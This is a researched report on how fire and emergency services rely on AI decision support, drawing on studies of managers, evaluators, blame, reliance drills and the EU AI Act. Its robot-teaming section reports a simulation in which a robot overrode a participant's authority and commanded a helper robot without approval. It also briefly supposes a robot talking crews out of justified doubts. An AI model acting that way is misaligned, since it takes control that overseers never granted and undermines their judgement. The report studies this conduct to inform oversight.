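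Cost further limits a manager's choice of product. *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management* (Foubert, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial products as extremely costly for a profession short of staff and funding. Several small jurisdictions told Greenberg and Anderson that cost was the main factor in their technology decisions. A manager who can afford only one product may have to accept its pattern of errors, even if another would miss fewer hazards.

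Managers may also block a tool for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, tested this in an online experiment with about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom, from first-line supervisors to senior leaders. Each manager watched one video of about two minutes that either gave neutral facts about AI companies, summarised evidence that AI makes workers more productive, or summarised evidence that it replaces them.

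Managers who saw the job-loss video were less willing to adopt AI or argue for it than those who saw the neutral video, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three of them scored below the neutral group's average. The productivity video made no significant difference on average, perhaps because more than 70% of managers already had a positive view of AI. It did make managers whose teams seldom used AI more willing to argue for it.

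The job-loss video also led managers to plan for fewer staff, so a wish to protect jobs can't fully explain their reluctance to adopt AI. They saw fewer benefits and more risks in AI, and these two changes contributed about equally to that reluctance. But the researchers measured intentions immediately after a video, and the reluctance may not last until managers decide whether to buy a system.

The effect could be weaker among emergency managers. Most of Greenberg and Anderson's participants expressed little fear that AI would displace workers, because their offices already had so few. Fire crews might be more sensitive to this risk. The system planned in Rotterdam could recommend one fire engine where the rules require two, and a crew leader might see that as a step towards cutting jobs.

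A chief may find it easier to overrule a reluctant crew leader than a company director would find it to overrule a department head, but the chief still depends on the crews to report whether the tool works. Merritt and colleagues cite a study of football factories in Pakistan, where workers who did not want a cost-saving technology misled the owners about it. A crew that dislikes a warning system could likewise report every false alarm and say little about the correct ones.

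### Deciding who sees the advice and who must use it

For *Exploring the Integration of AI Decision Support in the Philadelphia Fire Department*, Richio (2024) interviewed 12 members of the department, who averaged nearly 14 years' experience. The department was only beginning to introduce AI, so they mostly described what they expected. Richio also works there and knew most of the potential participants, so some may have given the answers they thought a colleague wanted.

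More than 80% of them wanted AI to provide information without distracting or overwhelming the user. One suggested sending as much relevant information as possible to the officer of the first crew on the way to the fire, and a broader picture to the incident commander. This would suit their different jobs but also give them different evidence. The officer might have a floor plan showing the nearest staircase, while the commander sees that the temperature there is rising.

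How a commander passes on AI advice can change what the crew relies on. If the commander says, "The software forecasts that the stairs will fail, but I can't see why," the crew can compare the forecast with what they see and feel. If the commander says only, "Stay off the stairs," the crew may not know that software was involved. In that case, counting how often crews obey would measure their reliance on the commander, not on the AI.

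Some managers will want everyone to use a tool the same way. One Philadelphia participant said, "We can't have people doing what they wanna do." Mixed use can be dangerous at a fire because if one crew uses the AI's map to search and another follows the usual routine, each may assume the other has checked the back bedrooms.

Managers who order crews to follow an AI program can make its use consistent without making reliance on it appropriate. Suppose a fire service used the hypothetical program A described earlier and required crews to leave after every warning. The rule would get them out before 18 of the 20 flashovers, but it would also cause 48 needless withdrawals. Crews would have to leave even when they could judge a warning to be false.

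Forbidding AI, or having no policy on it, may lead people to use it without their organisation knowing. Some of Greenberg and Anderson's participants, or their staff, used language models through personal accounts. Those who did said they entered only public information. Managers in organisations without an approved model worried that their staff, especially the less experienced, would miss errors and base recommendations on them. A manager who doesn't know that AI wrote part of a briefing has no reason to check that part differently.

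The same problem can arise between agencies. Some participants worried that they would be unable to understand or challenge actions that other organisations based on AI. Suppose a hospital asks for ten ambulances because its software predicts a surge of patients. An emergency manager who receives only the request might send ambulances away from a neighbourhood that needs them, without having personally used AI.

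### When an evaluator can see who follows the AI

Software can log each recommendation and what the user did next, while informal advice from a colleague leaves no record. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested whether people use AI differently when someone who can affect their career sees such a record. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 freelancers in the United States through Upwork, an online job marketplace, to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as bears and bicycles.

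In this judge-advisor design, workers could keep their first answer or switch to the AI's. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. Everyone earned $10, and 30% would be invited back for double the pay, based partly on a score from a human resources specialist.

Almog told a third of the workers that this evaluator would see only how many of their final answers were right, and told the rest that the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the evaluator had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task.

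| | Switching hidden from evaluator | Switching visible to evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the advice | 55% | 56% |
| Switched, as a share of all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, as a share of disagreements | 64% | 56% |
| Right after seeing the advice | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose switching was visible switched about four fewer times per 100 images than workers whose switching was hidden, and got almost three more images wrong. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were not clearly more accurate. They were also no better at choosing which advice to reject. Almog then cancelled a random 14% of the switches in the results of the workers whose switching was hidden. This reduced their gain from the AI to almost exactly that of the workers whose switching was visible.

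To find out what the workers feared, Almog let them choose one compliment for their public profile: that they worked hard, were skilled or had confidence in their own judgement. Confidence was the choice of 12% of the workers whose AI use would stay private and 26% of those who expected the profile to disclose whether they had used AI more than average. Almog had also reminded the second group that heavy AI use might worry employers. The reminder may have increased their concern, but it doesn't explain why they turned to confidence instead of skill.

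To reassure half of the workers whose switching was visible, Almog told them that the evaluator already knew about their good record on the platform. They used the AI no more than the other half did, and many said the reassurance had raised expectations they now had to meet.

The workers' fear had some basis, because they judged one another the same way. Ninety-three of them returned to rate 20 other workers' profiles, with a financial incentive to pick accurate partners. On a scale from 0 to 100, they added about 1 point for each extra percentage point of accuracy but subtracted 0.36 points for each extra percentage point of switching.

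Suppose a worker is 60% sure of an answer and believes that the AI's different answer is 85% likely to be right. Switching to the AI's answer on one of the 50 images raises the worker's expected accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, which would add 0.5 points to the score from such an evaluator. It also raises the switching rate by 2 percentage points, which would subtract 0.72 points. A worker who cared only about the score would therefore keep their own answer, despite believing that the AI's was more likely to be right.

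Almog published the first version of the paper in November 2025, with the same main results. These results are strong evidence about behaviour because the workers were doing a real job and believed that another job depended on it. But the images were harmless, the workers had never met the evaluator, and no one else's safety depended on their answers.

### How rank could change the effect

A command hierarchy could make people even more reluctant to be seen following AI. A firefighter may work under the same officer for years, and that officer may decide who gets promoted. Fear of seeming unsure could matter more for commanders, because their crews have to trust their judgement. A Philadelphia participant called the department "technology-resistant", so following a tablet's advice might look worse there than on a website that advertises AI work.

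Fire services also lack the clear accuracy score that Almog's evaluator had. After a fire, a manager seldom knows whether a different decision would have saved more people. Without such a score, the manager may give more weight to the record of who followed the AI. The fear could also affect how colleagues treat each other. Almog cites a study by Haiyang Yang and colleagues in which physicians judged peers who relied on generative AI to have weaker clinical skills.

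A chief's authority could also weaken or reverse the effect. If a chief orders everyone to consult a forecast, a commander who does so shows obedience rather than self-doubt. A chief who has spent much of the year's budget on the software may want to see it used often, and crews may follow its bad advice to keep usage high.

In Almog's mathematical model, accuracy falls whether a manager penalises or rewards reliance on the AI. If the AI has an 80% chance of being right, a person who cares only about accuracy should switch to its answer whenever they are less than 80% sure of their own. A person whose manager penalises reliance might switch only when they are less than 60% sure, and so reject advice that was more likely to be right than their own answer. If the manager rewards reliance, they might switch even when 90% sure, and give up answers that were more likely to be right than the AI's.

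A manager may have good reason to care about independent judgement, because the connection may fail at a fire and leave the commander without any forecast. Almog's evaluator, by contrast, needed to predict performance at a task where the AI would always be available. An officer who reaches 90% accuracy with software but only 50% without it could be a worse choice for command than one who reaches 85% with it and 80% without. Testing officers both with and without AI would reveal this difference, which can't be inferred from how often they follow the AI, because an officer may follow good advice often and still be able to manage alone.

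### Managers in simulated crises

Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University ran a simulation with almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals. Unlike Merritt's managers, they had to respond to a crisis, though it was a foreign government's interference in their country's election rather than a rescue. The participants came from the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Slovenia, according to the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches.

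Whyte assigned each participant to one of three versions. In the first, all the attackers were human hackers. In the second, AI helped the hackers with tactics. In the third, a "strategic" AI program directed the whole threat. In both versions with AI, the AI belonged to the adversary and gave participants no advice, so the experiment measured how people respond to a threat from AI rather than how much they rely on it.

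*Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (Whyte, 2025) reports that participants facing an AI-run attack doubted their training, hesitated to act and were more likely to ask for further intelligence. It describes them as unwilling to be assertive and wary of overstepping. Participants in the other versions of the scenario mostly responded as their training prescribed.

A small group who believed that AI could eventually replace their whole profession reacted in the opposite way, taking risks and acting against their training when they faced the AI-run attack. Whyte did not assign these beliefs at random, so the same people might have been less cautious for other reasons. Still, the finding suggests that a manager who expects a lot from AI may not handle it carefully.

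The two accounts differ on some details. The paper's abstract describes participants from across the United States, without mentioning the other countries, and reports that training influenced how much AI made people hesitate. According to the university's more specific account, experience and education influenced the response to AI-assisted hackers but made no difference when AI ran the attack. If so, general professional training may be least useful against AI-run attacks, the situation managers find strangest.

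A manager who hesitates and asks for more information may discover that the first report was wrong. There may have been time for this in the election scenario, but an incident commander who waits for another report may lose the only safe route out of a building. The published accounts describe how participants behaved, but not whether the cautious ones would have had worse results.

A later study by Whyte is closer to decision support. According to the VCU Wilder School, Whyte used two large simulations with military and policy professionals to compare no AI, AI as a decision-support tool, and AI with the authority to decide. When the AI was in charge, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. When the AI was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people usually do in a crisis.

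This suggests that managers might accept a fire forecast more readily than software that issues evacuation orders by itself. But participants' normal behavior doesn't show that they used the advice well, because they could have ignored the tool. The university's account doesn't include how often they followed right or wrong recommendations.

### Who gets the blame

The Philadelphia interviews show a strong expectation that responsibility stays with the officer in charge. One participant said that decisions at the fire would fall on the incident commander "with or without AI". Another called AI just another tool and insisted that "the decision is still mine". This rule is clear and gives commanders a reason to question bad advice. It is less fair if a chief orders a commander to use a tool and then holds only the commander responsible for its errors.

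Fire personnel in Japan blamed the crew for a hypothetical ambulance crash even when the ambulance was driving itself. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 people at a single fire station in Himeji to imagine an ambulance that needed no one on board to use the wheel or pedals, and then to choose who would be most responsible if it crashed.

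| Most responsible for the crash | Non-emergency driving | Emergency driving |
|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 people (61.8%) | 19 people (55.9%) |
| Driving system or its manufacturer | 8 people (23.5%) | 9 people (26.5%) |
| Fire department | 5 people (14.7%) | 6 people (17.6%) |

Participants trusted the ambulance less and felt more anxious about it in emergency driving, but 30 of the 34 blamed the same party in both situations. The 18 who blamed the crew both times assigned it about 85% of the responsibility on average. Few blamed the fire department most, even though its managers would presumably have chosen the vehicle and decided when crews could use it.

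A self-driving ambulance isn't decision support, because the crew makes no driving decisions. People might blame a crew even more if it had chosen to follow a recommendation. But the survey did not describe how the crash happened or whether anyone could have prevented it, so some participants may have imagined a crew member who saw the danger and failed to intervene. One of the two researchers works for the Himeji Fire Bureau, so some staff may have hesitated to blame their employer.

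Yamazoe and Yamaguchi connect their results to the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for cases where a person takes the blame for a machine they could barely control. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, blaming the crew can protect the manufacturer and the managers who bought the machine.

The expectation of blame can change whether people use a system at all. One participant in Himeji would not use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash that happened while the system was in control. With advice, the effect depends on which mistake a manager punishes more. Suppose a commander and an AI disagree about whether a roof will hold, and either mistake would do the same harm. A commander who wanted only to avoid blame would follow the AI if

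p < B / (B + A)

If wrongly overriding the AI and wrongly following it bring equal blame, a commander trying to minimise expected blame follows the AI when less than 50% confident in their own judgement. If wrongly overriding it brings three times as much blame, the limit rises to 75%, so a commander who is 70% sure that the AI is wrong would still follow it. If wrongly following it brings three times as much blame, the limit falls to 25%, and the commander would sometimes reject advice that is probably right.

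Most commanders also care about the people in the building, so blame is unlikely to be their only motive. The example still shows how a manager can cause overreliance or underreliance without mentioning the software. If investigators ask "Why did you ignore the warning?" after every death but never ask why anyone followed one, crews will learn that wrongly following a warning is safer for their careers than wrongly ignoring one.

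### Whether a second check helps

The strongest argument for supervision is that a manager may know something that the crew and the software don't. A commander outside can see smoke from a window that is out of the crew's sight, and a dispatcher may have heard that the staircase was under repair. More than 60% of the Philadelphia participants worried about depending too much on AI recommendations. They wanted people to keep assessing the scene for themselves, which a supervisor could insist on.

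A second check can also reject good advice. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The crew leader rejects 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. An incident commander then independently checks everything the crew leader accepted and rejects wrong and right recommendations at the same rates. On average, the commander catches 12 more wrong recommendations but also rejects about 45 more right ones.

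| | Wrong recommendations followed | Right recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Crew leader alone | 30 | 48 |
| Crew leader and commander | 18 | 93 |

The commander prevents 12 cases of following wrong advice but causes about 45 more rejections of right advice. This is worthwhile if the wrong advice would send crews onto failing floors and the rejected advice would only have saved some water, but not if the rejected advice would have led crews to trapped people.

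A second check helps less if people take less care because someone else is also checking. If the crew leader and the commander each catch only 20% of the wrong recommendations they see, crews will follow 32 out of 50, slightly more than when the crew leader worked alone and took more care. The commander's agreement also adds little if both trust the same mistaken dispatch notes.

Checking also takes time. In the earlier example of a temperature forecast, the crew had 30 seconds to get out. If the commander must spend 20 seconds getting approval from a more senior officer, the crew has 10 seconds left. An emergency manager deciding whether to open a shelter tomorrow has much more time for that check.

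Rank can also keep the person with the best evidence from speaking up. A junior firefighter might have to contradict both the software and the commander who has endorsed it, which could be even harder than what the junior doctors mentioned earlier faced. None of the studies of emergency services described here measured how often this happens. An exercise could easily test it if the commander told some crews the AI's forecast before asking what they could see, and told others only after they had answered.

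## Training, testing and rules against misplaced reliance

A fire service can guard against misplaced reliance before buying a system, during crew training and during operations. The law can require some of these safeguards. Rotterdam firefighters helped design one of the experiments below, but none appears to have tested a remedy on working responders.

| Stage | Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
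| Before purchase | Testing people and AI together | Experiment with nursing students and nurses |
| Before purchase | Replaying archived emergencies | Proposal |
| Training | Drills with planted AI errors | Proposal |
| Training | Practice without AI | Indirect, from doctors who lost skill |
| Operations | Passing morally sensitive decisions to a person | Simulation with 72 people |
| Operations | Repairing trust after an AI oversteps | Simulation with 30 people |
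| Operations | Keeping trust sufficient for the task | Proposal, drawing partly on a 22-person robot study |

### Testing people and AI together

The accuracy of the software on its own doesn't show how well commanders will decide when they use it. Morey, Rayo and Woods, whose nursing experiment showed how much damage misleading predictions can do, recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI performs well, moderately and poorly.

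Testers have to deliberately include cases that the program gets badly wrong. If it fails badly in 1 case in 200, a random set of 60 cases has about a 74% chance of containing no such failure. The engineers' own tests can show which kinds of case these are. For P-Flash, a fire service would include fires that start in closed bedrooms.

Suppose commanders judge a set of cases with and without a program, and two districts with different buildings are thinking of buying it.

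| AI's performance in the case | Commanders right without AI | Commanders right with AI | Share of cases, district A | Share of cases, district B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% | 90% | 85% | 40% |
| Mediocre | 70% | 72% | 10% | 20% |
| Bad | 70% | 40% | 5% | 40% |

In district A, the program would raise commanders' accuracy from 70% to about 86%. In district B, accuracy would fall to about 66%, perhaps because the district has many old warehouses unlike anything in the training data. Even district A might refuse the program if the cases it handled badly were the ones most likely to kill a crew.

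The test mainly requires commanders' time. Twenty commanders who spend two minutes on each of 60 cases need 40 hours in total, and the service may have to repeat the test when the vendor updates the software. An agency with one employee could not run the test alone, but several agencies could share the results for a product they all use.

### Replaying archived emergencies

*Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI should earn each increase in its independence. The proposal concerns AI agents that choose and analyse satellite images of a disaster, then make products such as flood maps that help direct rescue teams.

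| Level | What the agent does | What it needs to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds images and answers simple queries | It declares when no suitable image exists |
| 2 | Drafts a map that an analyst edits | Accuracy, with a map of its uncertainty |
| 3 | Carries out several steps, with checkpoints | Consistent results on past emergencies, and refusals when the data can't support an answer |
| 4 | Produces a finished map for a person to approve | Agreement with analysts during live events, and evidence they can re-run |
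| 5 | Acts without approval | Continued reliability, on low-consequence tasks only |

Public archives hold dated requests from past emergencies, the images available at the time and the maps that analysts delivered. Testers would give the agent an old request with the same images, then compare its map and speed with the analysts'. An agent that passed would next work on live emergencies without releasing its maps, and after that its maps would enter the normal quality checks. An agent that failed a stage would go back to the previous one.

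The agent would also repeat each task, because one correct answer may be luck. If it is right in *c* of *n* runs, the estimated chance that *k* runs would all be right is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *c*. An agent that is right in four of five runs sounds dependable. But there are ten ways to choose three of those five runs, and only four of them contain no error, so its score for three runs is 0.4.

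Angelidis and colleagues examined 12 benchmark studies and found that only one repeated its runs, three included questions with no possible answer, and none checked whether an agent's confidence matched its accuracy. In one benchmark, the model that solved the most answerable tasks rejected only 17% of the impossible ones, while a less accurate model rejected 90%. Newer models have overtaken the ones in these studies, so the error rates are out of date, but the gaps in testing remain. Angelidis and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports only the first two levels, and report that nobody has published a replay or live shadow test of such an agent.

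Replay endangers no one, but it tests the agent without the people who will use it. Analysts take part only at a later stage, when they run normal quality checks on the agent's maps, and the agent advances if they reject few of them. A low rejection rate could mean that the maps are good or that the analysts have stopped checking. Adding a few maps with known errors would help distinguish the two.

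The method would suit emergency calls better than building fires. A fire brigade may have records of its radio traffic, but it rarely has temperature readings from every room or evidence of what would have happened if the crew had taken a different staircase.

### Drills with planted errors

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose secretly adding errors to an AI's advice and recording whether staff catch them. They compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees. In their procedure, the organisation chooses an error that is important but not obvious, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for any harm and then corrects any overreliance, starting with a simple warning.

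In an office, drills that plant errors in AI output can take place during normal work. Hunter and colleagues suggest altering perhaps one in a thousand AI-drafted emails from doctors to patients, with the software blocking any altered email that a doctor tries to send. They advise more caution where people are short of time or can't reverse a decision. Where the risk is always too high, they recommend a separate training environment. Firefighters face both time pressure and irreversible decisions, so nobody should plant errors during a real fire.

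In a fireground drill, instructors could fill the east staircase of a training building with artificial smoke and leave the west one clear. The commander looks at the building and tells an observer which staircase the crew should use. A tablet then shows a map on which an instructor has changed the east staircase from "smoke" to "clear". The commander can check this by looking at the east windows or asking the crew what they see.

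If the commander first chose west but sends the crew east after seeing the AI's faulty map, an instructor stops the crew at the door and records overreliance. A commander who stays with west and reports the faulty map passes. Staying with west without reporting the error protects this crew but not the next one, so the observer records that separately. A commander who chose east before seeing the map also needs training, but the AI didn't cause that mistake.

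Suppose 20 commanders each do a drill of six runs, two with a planted error in the AI's advice and four with correct advice. They then take a course on AI mistakes and repeat the drill with new layouts.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right first choice against wrong advice | 18 of 30 (60%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Switched from a wrong first choice after right advice | 20 of 25 (80%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
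| Avoidable errors per 1,000 real decisions | 74 | 182 |

The last row assumes that 5% of the advice is wrong in real use and that commanders' first choices are as accurate as in the drill. Before the course, they would wrongly follow the AI about 15 times (50 × 30/40 × 40%) and wrongly reject it about 59 times (950 × 25/80 × 20%). Afterwards, these figures would be about 4 and 178. A service that scored only the planted errors would call the course a success, even though total avoidable mistakes had more than doubled.

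Hunter and colleagues recognise that drills could make people too sceptical, and suggest using debriefings to prevent this. Scoring the drill runs in which the AI gives correct advice would show whether the debriefings worked. Drills could also make staff anxious or lead them to use AI tools that their employer does not monitor. If the scores affected promotion, officers might reject good advice to look independent, as the freelancers in Almog's study did.

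Hunter and colleagues propose, but do not run, a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer difficult questions alone, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted errors followed by feedback. Research on scam emails gives a reason to run such a trial before spending much on drills. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. They found that training people when they fell for a fake email did not make them more resistant, and may have made them more vulnerable.

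### Keeping the skill to work without AI

An officer who always has a forecast may get less practice at reading smoke and could be worse off than before if the connection fails. Philadelphia firefighters and ambulance clinicians raised similar worries in the interviews described earlier.

A study of doctors provides some evidence that using AI can weaken people's skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. Commanders also see far fewer fires than endoscopists see patients,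 so their skills may fade between fires even without AI, which would make it harder to identify the effect of the software.

A good tool can be worth using even if commanders lose some skill. Suppose commanders are right 80% of the time before a program arrives. With the program they are right 90% of the time, but after years of using it they are right only 70% of the time without it. They would still do better overall than before if the program worked at more than half of fires. However, this assumes that the program fails at random. If heat and thick walls cut the connection at the worst fires, commanders would have to rely on their weakened judgement where good decisions matter most.

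A service could test its commanders before it introduces the software, then run perhaps one exercise in four without it and compare the scores over the years. Without that first test, the service could not tell whether skill had declined. Commanders could also state their own view of a fire before they open the forecast. As in the puzzle experiment, this could reduce overreliance but take some extra time. The delay would matter little on the drive to a fire but could be too long when a room is about to flash over.

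### Passing moral decisions to a person

Rotterdam's fire service uses robots to explore and extinguish fires in buildings that are too dangerous for crews. Firefighters mostly steer them by remote control, which takes up much of the operator's attention. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) describes a robot that would make routine decisions itself and pass morally sensitive ones to the operator. Morally sensitive decisions, such as whether to risk a crew to save a victim, are those that can affect someone's welfare, rights or values. The operator could take back any decision. The robot counts as decision support only when it leaves the choice to the operator.

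The worst failure would be for the robot to handle a moral decision as routine without the operator noticing. Verhagen and colleagues discussed this risk with five academic experts on human control of machines. The experts worried less about operators who step in unnecessarily, because they are at least paying attention. At a fire, though, every unnecessary intervention uses time that the operator may need for the next decision.

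The same researchers later tested the idea on a simulated fire with 72 people from their university and personal contacts. In Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, expert firefighters from Rotterdam helped to choose the features that make a decision sensitive, and 54 people then rated example situations. The researchers turned the ratings into formulas. For sending firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim, the formula was

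M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

Here M is moral sensitivity from 0 to 6, and R is how many more minutes the building can burn before it collapses. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety limit and 0 if it is above, and D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not.

Each participant worked with two simulated robots. A cautious one handed over decisions with a score above 3.5, and a more independent one handed over only those above 5. Suppose the building has 40 minutes left, the temperature is above the limit and the victim is far from the source. The score is 6.47 − 2 = 4.47, so the cautious robot would hand the decision over to the participant and the independent one would not. With 20 minutes left, the score would be 5.47 and both would hand it over.

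The cautious robot passed about 71% of decisions to participants and the independent one about 19%, yet only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference. Of those 38, 22 preferred the cautious robot and 11 the independent one. Participants less often overrode the cautious robot's choice of who should decide, and they rated that robot as slightly more moral. Participants who saw the possible consequences of each option took more decisions back from the robots, especially sensitive decisions, than those who saw no explanation or a chart of the features behind the score.

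An operator who takes back a decision does not necessarily make a better one. Most participants rescued every victim with either robot, and the simulated firefighters turned back whenever conditions were too dangerous, so a bad order could not kill them. The limits of 3.5 and 5 were based on how comfortable people felt about a robot deciding, rather than on who decided better. A service would need to repeat the test with its own operators and include cases where the formula misjudges the situation. Almost half of participants missed a large difference in the robots' independence, so operators may not know how much a robot is deciding for them.

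### When an AI acts without approval

An AI can also take control that nobody has given it. *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a search and rescue game in which 30 people from the author's social network each led two simulated robots, one of them a helper. The participant was supposed to decide what the helper did, but after about four minutes the other robot, without asking the participant, ordered the helper to assist it.

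It then promised to do better. For half of the participants, it also gave up some of its authority by giving advice instead of making firm statements, and it offered a button that stopped it from working with the helper. Participants rated their trust before the violation, just after it and at the end of the game.

| Average trust score | Before | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
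| Promise and reduced authority | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Trust kept falling in both groups, and the difference between the two repair strategies could be due to chance. Trust might have fallen further without the promise, but the study had no group without one for comparison. Participants also had other complaints by the end, such as not knowing which rooms the robots had searched. One participant seems to have missed the violation, and wrote that the robots had acted entirely on his or her decisions.

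Nine of the 15 people who had the button used it to stop the robots from working together, and five of those nine had lifted the ban by the end. People may therefore want the power to restrict a robot even if having it does not restore their trust. Lower trust may also have been the right response to a robot that had just ignored an order.

Webb and Hunt (2026) argue in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that a team needs enough trust for its task, rather than as much as possible. A crew might trust a slow robot to map an empty building, but not trust an unreliable drone to fly itself near civilians. The crew could try to raise its trust in the drone, or have a person steer it so that less trust is needed. If the crew trusts a robot too much, a timely warning about the robot's limits could correct that.

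Webb and Hunt want teams to agree, before a mission, on which tasks a robot may do alone, what will cause control to pass to a person, and who is responsible at each stage. Crews could easily do this in training, but they would have hardly any time for it in an emergency with an unfamiliar robot. Webb and Hunt therefore suggest that emergency services adopt a standard approach.

They also want robots to estimate trust during the mission from people's behaviour, such as how often they intervene and how quickly they decide. In an earlier study, 22 people each searched a room of about 200 square metres with two robots. Some experienced a deliberate break in communication, and one participant said of it, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most.

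Such measures of trust could easily mislead at a fire. A commander may decide quickly because a roof is sagging, not because they trust the robot. A robot that tried to win back falling trust could also talk a crew out of a justified doubt. Webb and Hunt's framework is a proposal. The agreement before a mission doesn't depend on the robot reading trust correctly.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or set priorities for doing so, or triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) repeat this list. Software like Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts and the Swedish ambulance tool would fall within it. The list does not include flashover forecasts or drone detectors, so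 these would be high-risk only if another part of the Act covered them.

An AI system can count as high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. In the guidelines' section on public benefits, the European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about an application. The chatbot is high-risk because its answers materially influence the official's decision. By the same reasoning, a program that only recommends which caller gets an ambulance would also be high-risk.

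Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically or too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

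These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the start date for this group of systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same new date. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. Systems that public authorities already use may have longer. Before the amendment, datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gave their final deadline as 2 August 2030.

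The amendment also weakened a duty that covers every organisation using AI, whatever the risk. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas previously they had to ensure that staff understood it well enough. The document cites the burden on smaller organisations as the reason for this change, and attributes the wider delays partly to technical standards that were not ready.

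Even when the high-risk rules apply, a service could follow them and still have a reliance problem. The Act requires that people can override the software but sets no limit on how often they may follow wrong advice or reject right advice. The Swedish dispatchers, for example, could override their tool but barely used its confidence marks. To show that its oversight worked, a service would need results from joint tests or drills.

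In April 2025, the White House budget office told US federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. The memorandum covers the Forest Service, which fights wildfires, but not city fire departments. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. An agency could therefore argue that a fire forecast needs none of these checks because it is only one of many things a commander considers, even if commanders nearly always follow it.
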